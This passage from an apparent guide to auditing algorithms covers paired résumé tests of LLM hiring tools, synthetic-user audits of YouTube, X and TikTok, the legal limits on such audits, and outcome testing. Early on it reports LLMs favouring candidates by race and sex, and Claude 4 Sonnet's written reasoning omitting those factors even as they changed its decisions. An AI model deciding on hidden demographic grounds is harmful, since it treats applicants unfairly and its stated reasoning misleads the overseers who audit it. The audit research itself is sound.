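In most of these studies, the researchers wrote their own prompts. An employer's prompt may include a company description, a hiring quota and instructions about fairness, and these can change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple prompt that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no gap. They then added Meta's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same instructions against bias.

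The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across conditions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but deleting it made little difference. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

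This seems to conflict with Gaebler and colleagues' finding that changes to the prompt mattered little. But they tried their variations on only one model and never added details about company culture or a strict quota. Karvonen and Marks's scenarios usually lacked a detailed job description, so they also don't fully reproduce a real hiring process. An auditor of a particular tool should use the employer's actual prompt and settings or, if those aren't available, submit the pairs through the employer's application form.

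### Opposite effects behind one average

In the example of 1,000 résumés, the gap is 2 points, but the tool changed its decision on 100 of them, favouring men in 60 cases and women in 40. Some of those changes may be random. If resubmitting identical résumés changes 80 decisions in every 1,000, most of the 100 probably have little to do with the name. Random changes fall about equally on both sides, so they would not explain the gap.

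Real effects in opposite directions can also cancel out when occupations are combined, as they did for the driving and clerical jobs. If the tool favoured men in 50 pairs and women in 10 among 500 engineering résumés, and did the reverse among 500 nursing résumés, McNemar's statistic would be about 27 for each occupation but zero for the two combined.

Nghiem and colleagues looked for such hidden effects in a two-stage process. One model wrote a four-sentence summary of each résumé, ending with a judgement of how well the applicant suited the job, and a second model scored the applicant from 1 to 10. Each résumé appeared under eight names, covering four races and both sexes. When GPT-4o-mini scored applicants on the summary's last sentence alone, the groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but for 14% of the résumés, the highest and lowest of the eight scores were at least two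 points apart. With a cut-off of 6, two names on the same résumé led to different decisions 8.8% of the time.

Much of this was instability that might affect any applicant. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the tone of the last sentence unusually strongly, the tone also changed unusually strongly when the researchers submitted the same name twice. An applicant who fails on Monday but would have passed on Tuesday can legitimately complain that the decision was arbitrary, but that alone doesn't show bias. The auditor should report how often decisions change when the name changes, how often they change when it stays the same, and whether the difference favours one group.

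### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

Paired tests of human employers face an objection that holds even when the two résumés match perfectly. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised it in 1993, and Neumark formalized it in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). A résumé shows only some of the qualities an employer wants. The employer may believe that the unseen qualities, such as reliability, are the same on average in men and women but vary more among men.

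Suppose the visible part of a résumé is worth 60 points and the employer interviews anyone whose total, including unseen qualities, reaches 70. The unseen part averages zero for both sexes, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 8 for women. About 16% of men and 11% of women would reach 70, so the test would show a gap in favour of men even though the employer applies the same standard to everyone. If the researchers had written stronger résumés, worth 80 points, about 84% of men and 89% of women would reach 70, so the direction of the gap depends on the quality of the résumés the researchers chose.

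Let q be the visible quality, c the threshold, σₘ and σ_w the standard deviations for men and women, and d any bonus or penalty the employer applies to women. Φ converts a value into a probability under the normal curve.

- chance that a man gets an interview: Φ[(q − c) ÷ σₘ]
- chance that a woman gets an interview: Φ[(q + d − c) ÷ σ_w]

The researcher wants to know d but cannot separate it from the difference between σₘ and σ_w by testing at only one level of quality. Neumark solves this by varying the qualifications as well as the names. Raising q from 60 to 80 moves the value in brackets from −1 to 1 for men and from −1.25 to 1.25 for women. These are changes of 2 and 2.5, so the women's standard deviation is 2/2.5 = 0.8 times the men's. The researcher can then solve for d, which is zero in this example.

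The method assumes that employers value a qualification equally whoever holds it. That assumption would fail if, for instance, they discounted a woman's management experience. Researchers can partly check it by varying several qualifications, each of which should yield the same ratio.

*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to the ten studies that had varied qualifications in a suitable way. The evidence of housing discrimination remained robust. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. An estimate that loses significance may still reflect discrimination, but the size of many published gaps is less certain than it looked.

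In audits of models, the objection matters less when the auditor can see a score. The bias in Neumark's analysis comes from the yes-or-no threshold and would not arise with a continuous outcome such as a wage offer. Gaebler and colleagues' ratings and Keita and colleagues' salary estimates are closer to continuous outcomes. Gao and colleagues recorded only yes or no, so the gaps they found among applicants for entry-level jobs might shrink or reverse with stronger or weaker profiles. In Karvonen and Marks's study, the gap returned when only the top 10% could pass, which is consistent with a threshold effect but does not establish one.

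An economist measuring an employer's prejudice needs to isolate d, but an auditor testing the promise that equal records earn equal scores does not. If a tool passes more men at one level of quality and more women at another, the promise is false at both levels. The auditor does need to know where each gap occurs. Submitting another thousand résumés to a model costs little, so the auditor can run the pairs at many levels of experience and several cut-offs, and report the gap at each.

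## Impersonating users with synthetic accounts

An auditor can test the résumé tool by submitting one document under two names, because the score depends only on the submission. A social media platform, by contrast, selects each post or video using information about the account, such as its registered age and location, and its history of views, likes and skips. To run a paired test on a feed, an auditor therefore needs pairs of accounts, each with a history.

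Volunteers have real histories, but the auditor cannot choose those histories. A 55-year-old volunteer differs from a 25-year-old in viewing habits as well as in age, so comparing their feeds cannot separate the platform's response to age from its response to behaviour. With synthetic users, the auditor's software controls both age and behaviour. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, point out that earlier synthetic-user audits usually had the same problem, because their scripts made different types of user behave differently.

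### Running the test

An auditor might want to know whether a video platform recommends harmful dieting videos more often to 15-year-olds than to 25-year-olds who behave the same way.

1. Create the accounts. The auditor sets up 40 accounts by the same method over the same few days, with neutral profile pictures.
2. Assign the signal at random. The auditor randomly picks 20 accounts to register as 15-year-olds, and registers the others as 25-year-olds. If the auditor created all the teenage accounts first, the creation date would be a confounder.
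3. Train the accounts. Each one watches the same ten dieting videos in random order, which gives the platform a reason to personalise the feed.
4. Hold the behaviour fixed. From then on, every account follows one rule, such as finishing any video about dieting and skipping everything else after three seconds.
5. Run matched controls. Another 40 accounts, with the same split of ages, skip the dieting videos. They show what each age group receives without any apparent interest in dieting.
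6. Log every exposure. The software records each recommendation that appears, with its position, time and account, including those that the account never opens.
7. Count the losses. Platforms lock or suspend accounts that look automated, so the auditor compares the number of surviving accounts in each condition at every stage.

The groups may no longer be comparable, despite random assignment, if one loses more accounts than another. For example, if the platform suspends the teenage accounts that watch the most harmful videos, the remaining accounts will make the teenage feed look safer than it is.

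The auditor should also check that the training worked. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes an audit of housing adverts in which researchers built each profile by visiting websites popular with one demographic group. They then tested whether the profiles attracted different adverts in a category typical of that group but unrelated to the training. Without this check, equal results could mean that the platform treats the groups alike or that it did not detect the difference between them.

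### Controlling for noise

Two accounts that behave identically will still see different videos. New uploads appear constantly, recommendations may contain a random element, and platforms often test different versions of their software on different accounts. The auditor can remove some of this variation. Running the accounts at the same time gives them the same supply of new videos, and connecting them from the same place avoids unintended differences in location. Using a fresh browser for each account prevents cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors, from carrying one account's history over to another.

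Auditors can measure the remaining variation with identical twin accounts, which share every signal and follow the same rule. Suppose harmful videos make up 9% of recommendations to the teenage accounts and 6% to the adult accounts, and the difference between twins has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A 3-point gap between one teenage account and one adult account could easily be due to chance. But with 20 accounts of each type, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 4/√20, or about 0.9 points. The gap is then about 3.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

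A permutation test can confirm this without a formula for the noise. The auditor's software shuffles the ages among the 40 accounts thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the result is significant at the 5% level. The test also allows for the correlation between recommendations to the same account, because each account's recommendations stay together in every shuffle.

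### YouTube in Kyrgyzstan

Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) used several of these controls in *Empire Amplifier*. Parents in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, had told researchers they feared that YouTube was steering their children from Kyrgyz towards Russian. The team ran its software on machines inside the country and used a new, isolated browser for every trial. To test the effect of location, the team had the software open the YouTube homepage 232 times in Bishkek and, at the same time, 232 times in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. The shares of Kyrgyz and Russian videos did not differ significantly between the two places.

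The team then gave synthetic users watch histories without logging them in to Google accounts. Each user watched ten videos from one of four lists (Kyrgyz or Russian, for children or for adults), then browsed for eight steps, and the software recorded the top six recommendations at each step. A history of Russian children's videos led to mostly Russian recommendations throughout. After Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz was the most common language at first, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words were both more common than Kyrgyz ones.

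Synthetic users that had watched Kyrgyz videos aimed at adults continued to get mostly Kyrgyz recommendations. The same happened when a synthetic user watched the videos for adults first and then those for children, as if a parent had handed a phone to a child. Escher and colleagues therefore suggest that families share devices.

The team excluded trials in which a video had disappeared before anyone could label its language, leaving 41 to 47 trials for each of the four main histories. If videos in one language disappear more often than those in another, these exclusions could bias the comparison.

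### An audit of X after the 2024 election

Morosini and colleagues ran accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. A language model, GPT-4o, chose the accounts' actions. The team wrote 14 personas, basing characteristics such as age, race and education on census data, and political outlook on the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. They planned to create 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in total, and divide them at random among four conditions.

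One persona was a white woman aged 30 to 49 in New York, with a bachelor's degree and conservative views. In the baseline condition, the account's display name, birth date and internet address all matched this description. The other three conditions each changed one signal, giving the account an internet address in Ohio, a birth date that made her 50 to 64, or a man's display name. The model received the original description in all four conditions, so it acted as the woman from New York even when the X account had a man's name.

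Each account was scheduled to browse for eight ten-minute sessions a day. Four sessions used the For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and four used the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The model could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

The design measures what Morosini and colleagues call the policy-conditional signal response:

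Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here π is the policy that turns a post into an action. In this study, the policy is GPT-4o with its persona description. S is the set of signals available to X, and s₀ and s₁ are two versions of it, such as a woman's name and a man's name. Y is the outcome, for example the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E denotes its average. A comparison of real men and women would change both S and π.

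In the formula, both accounts follow the same rule, but their actions can still differ. If X shows more posts about football to the account with the man's name, the model may click "like" on some of them, and X may then show that account more of them. The measured effect includes this feedback. To isolate the direct effect of the name on what X shows, an auditor would need accounts that perform the same actions whatever they see.

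The paper's abstract refers to 1,120 accounts, but only 826 ran because the rest failed verification during creation. Those that ran were active for 13 days on average, with no significant difference between conditions. The failures at creation are more concerning, because 219 of the 280 accounts planned for the baseline condition ran (78%), compared with 191 of the 280 planned for the location condition (68%). A two-sample z-test gives 2.7 for this pair, while a test of all four conditions gives a p-value of about 0.06. Morosini and colleagues argue that these failures only reduce the sample, because the accounts within each group were interchangeable. That holds only if X's reasons for rejecting some accounts are unrelated to how it treats the others.

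### What the For You feed amplified

The team measured amplification as the relative difference between the two feeds:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

The table gives Morosini and colleagues' results, with the For You shares calculated from the other figures. Polarising posts are those that set social groups against each other in moral terms.

| Type of post | Following | For You | Amplification | 95% interval |
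|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

The result for left-leaning posts is not significant, and the largest relative increase, for toxic posts, amounts to about 1.5 percentage points. Some results also differed by the personas' political leaning, which the averages do not show. Toxic posts were 80.3% more common in For You for the eight left-leaning personas but did not change significantly for the six right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts increased by similar amounts for both groups, while left-leaning posts fell by 17% for the right-leaning personas. With so few personas in each group, the published intervals may understate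 the uncertainty.

All the accounts were new, which may explain part of the pattern. On their first day, before X had much data on them, right-leaning posts were already 29.8% more common in For You than in Following. The figures cover only what new accounts saw during an unusually political month in 2024, so they may not apply to established accounts or to X today.

The Following feed is also an imperfect baseline. It contains only posts from followed accounts, while For You draws on a wider pool, so the two feeds can differ for reasons other than ranking. GPT-4o chose which accounts to follow from X's suggestions, which may have tilted both feeds. Even in Following, right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones, although most of the personas leaned left.

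Labelling errors could contribute too. A second language model classified posts as left-leaning or right-leaning, and the team checked its classifications against 200 posts labelled by hand. If those 200 had the same political mix as the Following feed, only about 13 were left-leaning, too few to reliably measure the model's accuracy on left-leaning posts.

### The effects of age, gender and location

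The team tested the three signals using the percentage-point difference between the two feeds as the outcome. Pooled across all personas, the signals had little effect. Of 18 estimates (one for each signal on each of six types of content), two were significant before correction. Amplification of toxic posts was 0.8 points higher for accounts with an older registered age, and amplification of polarising posts was 1.6 points lower for those with a more urban location. Neither result was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and gender had no significant effect on any type of content.

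The team also estimated the effects separately for each persona, which gave 42 effects per type of content. They then tested jointly whether all 42 could be zero. They rejected this hypothesis for all six types, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.022, and all six results remained significant after correction. Of the 252 individual effects, 26 were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled estimate, as they did in the example of drivers and clerks. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's response to a signal depends on the type of user.

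This evidence is weaker than the evidence of amplification. Each combination of persona and condition had only about 15 accounts, and the team calls the analysis exploratory. Joint tests of many effects in small groups can reject the null hypothesis too often, so a permutation test within each persona would be a useful check. One persona may also provide an accidental control, because its location changed only within California and the service that supplied the internet addresses assigned them only by state. X probably could not detect the change, in which case any apparent effect in that group would be noise.

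The pooled results do not prove that X ignores these signals either. Users declare their age when they register, but X would have to infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address, and the team could not confirm that it does. Subtracting the Following feed could also hide an effect. If X suggests different accounts to follow in Ohio and New York, both feeds will differ between the two states, and the subtraction will remove part of that difference.

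### Scripted and model-driven users

The synthetic users in the YouTube audit followed a script: they watched ten listed videos, then browsed at random. Another auditor can inspect the script and rerun it exactly. But a script cannot react to content its author did not foresee, and random browsing resembles no particular viewer. A child who likes Kyrgyz cartoons would probably keep choosing them, and might not have drifted towards English as the synthetic users did.

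A language model can react to any post in a way that fits its persona. It also lets the auditor set a synthetic user's political outlook in advance. With real users, researchers often have to infer that outlook from behaviour that the platform's recommendations have already influenced.

However, the model adds habits that few X users are likely to share. GPT-4o opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6%, and followed just 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. The instructions contributed to this by telling the model to act on at least one in every five posts. The model also judged each post with no memory of earlier ones, and the time it spent on a post depended on processing speed, not interest. Its instructions included Pew's general description of each political group, so it may have acted out a stereotype.

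Morosini and colleagues argue that the model's biases cancel out when they compare conditions within a persona. This is true if a bias adds the same amount to both sides. For example, if the model's habits add two points to the share of toxic posts under both a man's and a woman's name, the subtraction removes them. But if X treats men and women differently only after they have followed several authors, the difference would not appear in the data, because GPT-4o almost never followed anyone while browsing. The biases also may not cancel in the amplification figures, because the model's likes and other actions helped to shape the feeds.

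An auditor can repeat part of the test with a second model or a simple script to see whether the result changes. The auditor should also save the instructions, the model version and every response, in case the provider retires the model. To learn whether either kind of synthetic user sees what real people see, the auditor also needs data from real people.

### Terms of service and the law

Platforms' terms of service commonly prohibit false accounts and automated data collection. In the United States, researchers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Two rulings reduced this risk, though less than many accounts suggest.

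*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, is named after Christian Sandvig, who had proposed the five audit designs in 2014. By 2020, only the claim of two other researchers, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, remained. They planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on sites such as LinkedIn to test whether race, sex or age affected how candidates were ranked. The court held that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge warned that a broader reading risked turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". To violate the Act, a user must bypass a barrier that checks who is entitled to enter, such as a password. Wilson and Mislove would not be doing so, because they would log in to accounts they had created.

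The court dismissed the case without establishing a right to create false accounts or deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. It noted that breaking terms of service may still have consequences under civil law. It also left open whether a platform can withdraw permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, and whether researchers may use false or borrowed business credentials to enter a restricted part of a site.

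In the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, the researchers' lawyers describe the ruling as "just one judge's opinion" and note that no court order prevented a prosecution. In 2018, the same court had read the Act as prohibiting fictitious accounts. Morosini and colleagues nevertheless cite the case as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate terms of service.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) then decided *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who had searched a database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held by six votes to three that a person does not violate the Act by using permitted access for an unauthorised purpose.

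The Ada Lovelace Institute reports this as a ruling that violations of websites' terms of service fall outside the Act. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as limits on access or contracts and policies can too. The Brookings Institution's *Reining in overly broad interpretations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* quotes the footnote and concludes that the risk is lower but remains. The digital rights group EFF is more optimistic, arguing from the rest of the opinion that a company cannot easily create a crime by rewording its terms.

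Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data on their services. To qualify, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data.

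Article 40 does not mention false accounts, though, and a feed that a platform assembles for one logged-in user may not count as public. A synthetic-user audit in the EU may therefore still breach a platform's terms. Other parts of the article cover access to internal data.

### Effects on real users

Synthetic users interact with people who have not agreed to take part. The accounts run by Morosini and colleagues posted nothing, and the team obtained an exemption from ethics review. But the accounts liked 14,095 posts in the weeks after an election. Each like raises a post's public like count and may influence what the platform shows other people.

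The Ada Lovelace Institute considers the effects of synthetic users almost negligible on large platforms, where they make up a tiny share of all users. On a small platform or an obscure topic, a few hundred accounts could change what the system recommends, and the auditor would then partly be measuring their own influence. Auditors can reduce this risk by using no more accounts than the sample calculation requires and by avoiding posts and messages.

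Fictitious jobs and applicants can waste people's time. Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every fictitious job advertisement and profile that the job or person was not real. But synthetic users can spare real people from being studied. Escher and colleagues chose them partly to avoid monitoring what real children watched.

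## Checking synthetic users against real ones

In the invented dieting-video audit, 9% of the videos recommended to the teenage accounts were harmful, a higher share than for the adult accounts. To conclude that the platform responds to registered age, the auditor needs internal validity, meaning that the comparison between the accounts is sound. To conclude that 9% of what real 15-year-olds see is harmful, the auditor needs external validity, meaning that the result carries over to people, and random assignment does not provide it.

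Synthetic users usually have new accounts and narrow tastes. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, gave each account a single interest. The paper acknowledges that real adolescents have several interests and that platforms adjust their recommendations over time.

A large recent audit had problems of both kinds. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long trials. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then up to 1,200 recommended videos. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. But eight of the 12 channels used to train the Democratic accounts belonged to office-holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok's recommendations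 may therefore have depended on the type of creator as well as the party, which threatens the audit's internal validity.

To check whether the audit's findings applied to real users, the team surveyed 1,008 TikTok users. Republicans were more likely to report a shift towards their own party's content. This is weak support for the audit because the sample was not representative. The survey also asked about changes over a year in which Donald Trump won the election, whereas the audit measured what week-old accounts saw.

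Auditors can also check whether the platform registered what their accounts did. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of two earlier audits in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, then used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary users who used only TikTok's website. The team had found that watching a video influenced recommendations more than following its creator, the reverse of the earlier result. The results may differ because TikTok changed in the three years between them, or because it never counted the follows.

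### The disagreement over YouTube

In the late 2010s, critics accused YouTube of leading viewers towards more and more extreme videos. In 2019 the company changed its system to recommend less of what it called borderline content. The main studies in the dispute used data from 2020 to early 2023, so they cannot test the system that prompted the accusation, and their data is now out of date too.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 synthetic users for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece, then followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps. The team scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the people who shared them on Twitter and which politicians and commentators those people followed.

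For the very-right users, the average score of the very-right videos they watched rose only from +0.77 to +0.79. The share of recommendations from channels on existing lists of conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose more, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the synthetic users encountered at least one such recommendation. Even with a 2% chance at each step, a third of users would encounter one within 20 steps.

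The team's preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), used the same 100,000 users and claimed that YouTube led partisans to "increasingly radical content". It estimated a rise from +0.78 to +0.83 for the right. In the published version, the team weakened this claim and reported no meaningful increase in extremity.

Audits with synthetic users also disagreed about the direction of any bias. The published paper, based on 100,000 users who were not logged in, suggested a bias towards the right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, based on 360 logged-in users, reached the opposite conclusion. The difference in login status may partly explain the disagreement.

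Studies of real viewers found less cause for alarm. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used data from a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the videos participants watched and those YouTube recommended. Only 3% of participants who did not already subscribe to an alternative or extremist channel watched a video from one after a recommendation. Most viewing of these channels came from a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites.

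Even 3% would be many people on a platform of YouTube's size, and some viewers may have been radicalised before 2019. The two sets of results are compatible. Haroon's team measured what happens to a user who accepts every recommendation, and acknowledged that they had no data on what real users click. Chen's team measured how often people reached these channels by following recommendations.

### The amplification paradox

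Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, asked how an algorithm could favour extreme content without driving people to watch it. They simulated 600 users and 600 items in five political categories, from far left to far right. The extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The simulated recommender offered each user 20 items at a time, based on what similar users had consumed.

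In the first simulation, users chose at random from what the recommender offered. Among those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose in 20 steps from about 13%, close to the 12.5% share in the catalogue, to about 17%. This simulation resembles the audits in which synthetic users follow every recommendation.

In the second simulation, users chose items in proportion to their utility, or how much they valued each item. Suppose three of the 20 videos on offer are far-right, and a viewer values each of them a tenth as much as each of the other 17. Someone choosing at random would pick a far-right video 15% of the time, but this viewer would do so only 1.7% of the time (0.3 ÷ 17.3). The recommender then learns from the viewer's choice and becomes less likely to offer such videos again.

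To decide whether the recommender had amplified a topic, the researchers compared each user's consumption with a baseline:

relative utility of a topic = utility of all items on that topic ÷ utility of all items in the catalogue

The baseline is the share of the topic that the user would consume by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Consumption of far-left and far-right items never exceeded this baseline, so by this measure the recommender reduced extreme consumption, even though blindly following it led towards the extremes.

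Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the model to an existence proof. It shows that one recommender can produce both findings, but not that YouTube works this way. They tested only one set of parameters and kept users' preferences fixed. The model therefore excludes the possibility behind the fear of radicalisation, that watching such videos changes what people want.

### Counterfactual bots

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined real histories with synthetic accounts. They drew the histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded. From these they selected 125 sequences of 120 videos each. Heavy viewers of far-right content supplied 93 of the sequences.

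Four logged-in accounts watched the first 60 videos in a sequence, so YouTube had the same evidence about each. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules:

- take the top "up next" recommendation
- pick at random from the sidebar
- pick at random from the homepage

Repeating this two or three times for each sequence took about 445 days of viewing time, which the team compressed by running accounts in parallel and shortening each video.

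The gap is the political score of what the person watched minus the score of what a rule-following account watched. A positive gap means that the person went further than the recommendations would have led. The estimated baseline gap was 0.029 for "up next" and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, whom the recommendations would have led towards more moderate videos.

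In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

This is stronger evidence about far-right viewers than an audit with invented histories provides. But YouTube's recommendations had already influenced what the real people watched, so their histories do not show what they would have chosen without a recommender. The team also replayed several months of viewing in two or three days and had no data from phones. They scored whole channels, so an extreme video on a moderate channel would count as moderate.

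### Records from real users

Diakopoulos argues that data donated by real people is better evidence of their experience than data from simulated users. For *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed 9.2 million video views from histories that 347 TikTok users had requested from the company and donated. They estimated that TikTok drew on a user's known interests to choose 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos it showed them.

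The auditor cannot choose what these volunteers have watched, and the volunteers may differ from other users. About 800,000 of the 4.9 million different videos in the donated histories had also been deleted or made private by the time researchers collected the videos' descriptions. These missing videos may be the most important ones for an audit of harmful content.

A browser extension can save recommendations as they appear, including those the user ignores. However, it misses recommendations shown in phone apps, and only 1,181 of the 4,000 people surveyed installed the one Chen's team used.

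Other extensions change the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up the feed for some participants and down for others, assigned at random. This shifted participants' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, but they could reorder only the posts that X had already supplied.

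Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, they varied the recommendations or the sequence of videos. In three of the experiments, participants chose from either a balanced set of recommendations or one in which three of every four videos shared the slant of the last video watched. The slanted set changed what people watched but had little effect on their political attitudes, so an auditor should not treat a change in exposure as a change in opinion. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments cannot rule out effects from months of viewing.

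### Experiments run by the platform

A platform can randomly assign its existing users to different algorithms. Morosini and colleagues consider this the strongest way to establish cause, but note that such experiments are rare and happen only when the platform allows them.

When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group to study the reach of politicians' posts in seven countries in 2020. In six of them, ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left. In Britain, the increase was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The synthetic users on X in 2024 also saw more right-leaning posts in the ranked feed. The similarity makes it less likely that the 2024 result came only from the synthetic users' artificial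 behaviour, although the company had changed owners and algorithms between the two studies.

Even this experiment did not isolate the algorithm completely. People with chronological feeds followed others whose feeds were ranked, so ranking could influence which posts reached them through reshares.

Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved a random group of consenting Facebook users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the ranked feed, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) then pointed out that Meta had introduced dozens of emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, which changed the ranked feed used for comparison. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude from the study that Facebook's usual algorithm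 reduces misinformation.

The random assignment was still sound because both groups took part over the same period. The problem was external validity, since the ranked feed in the experiment was not the one Facebook normally ran. An auditor who relies on a platform's experiment therefore needs a dated list of changes to the algorithm.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What the auditor controls | Main costs and limits |
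|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users | Signals and behaviour | Artificial behaviour, suspended accounts |
| Counterfactual bots | Behaviour after a real history | Needs a panel of real histories and long running times |
| Donated data | Nothing | Volunteers, deleted content, no comparison group |
| Recording extension | Nothing | Few installations, usually no phone apps |
| Reordering extension | Order of the posts supplied | Recruitment, short duration |
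| Platform experiment | The algorithm, if the platform agrees | Dependence on the platform, undisclosed changes |

The auditor should choose the design according to the claim:

- To test whether a platform responds to a signal such as age, use synthetic users with the same behaviour.
- To estimate how many people see something, use donated data or a recording extension, with a sample that resembles the platform's users.
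- To test whether recommendations lead people further than their own choices do, use counterfactual bots.
- To test whether a feed changes opinions, randomly assign real people to different feeds and survey them.

A claim about harm to the public usually needs at least two of these. Suppose 9% of recommendations are harmful for synthetic 15-year-olds who finish every dieting video, and 1% are harmful for those who skip such videos. If donated data show that 5% of real 15-year-olds behave like the first group and the rest like the second, the expected average is 0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.4%. The auditor can compare the 9% with the donated feeds of heavy viewers and the 1.4% with the average across all donated feeds. If the heavy viewers' feeds contain far less than 9%, the auditor should rerun the test with longer-established accounts and more realistic viewing before making any claim about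 real teenagers.

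## Testing the recorded outcomes of real decisions

Outcome testing requires records of decisions a system has already made. It compares those decisions, and what later happened to the people concerned, across groups. The records can show how many real people the system turned down, and whether those it accepted went on to repay the loan or do well in the job. Paired tests and synthetic users cannot show this, because they test only how the system responds to inputs an auditor has written.

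### From records to comparisons

Suppose a lender's software estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves anyone whose chance is at least 60%. An auditor would take these steps:

1. Obtain the records. The auditor asks for every application over a fixed period, including refusals and withdrawals, with the score, decision, date and software version. A file of approved loans alone cannot yield a selection rate.
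2. Add group membership, preferably as the applicants themselves reported it.
3. Add later events. The auditor checks whether each borrower repaid within, say, two years, and leaves out more recent loans. Otherwise a group that borrowed later would look more reliable only because its loans had had less time to fail.
4. Compare the groups' selection rates, error rates and calibration.

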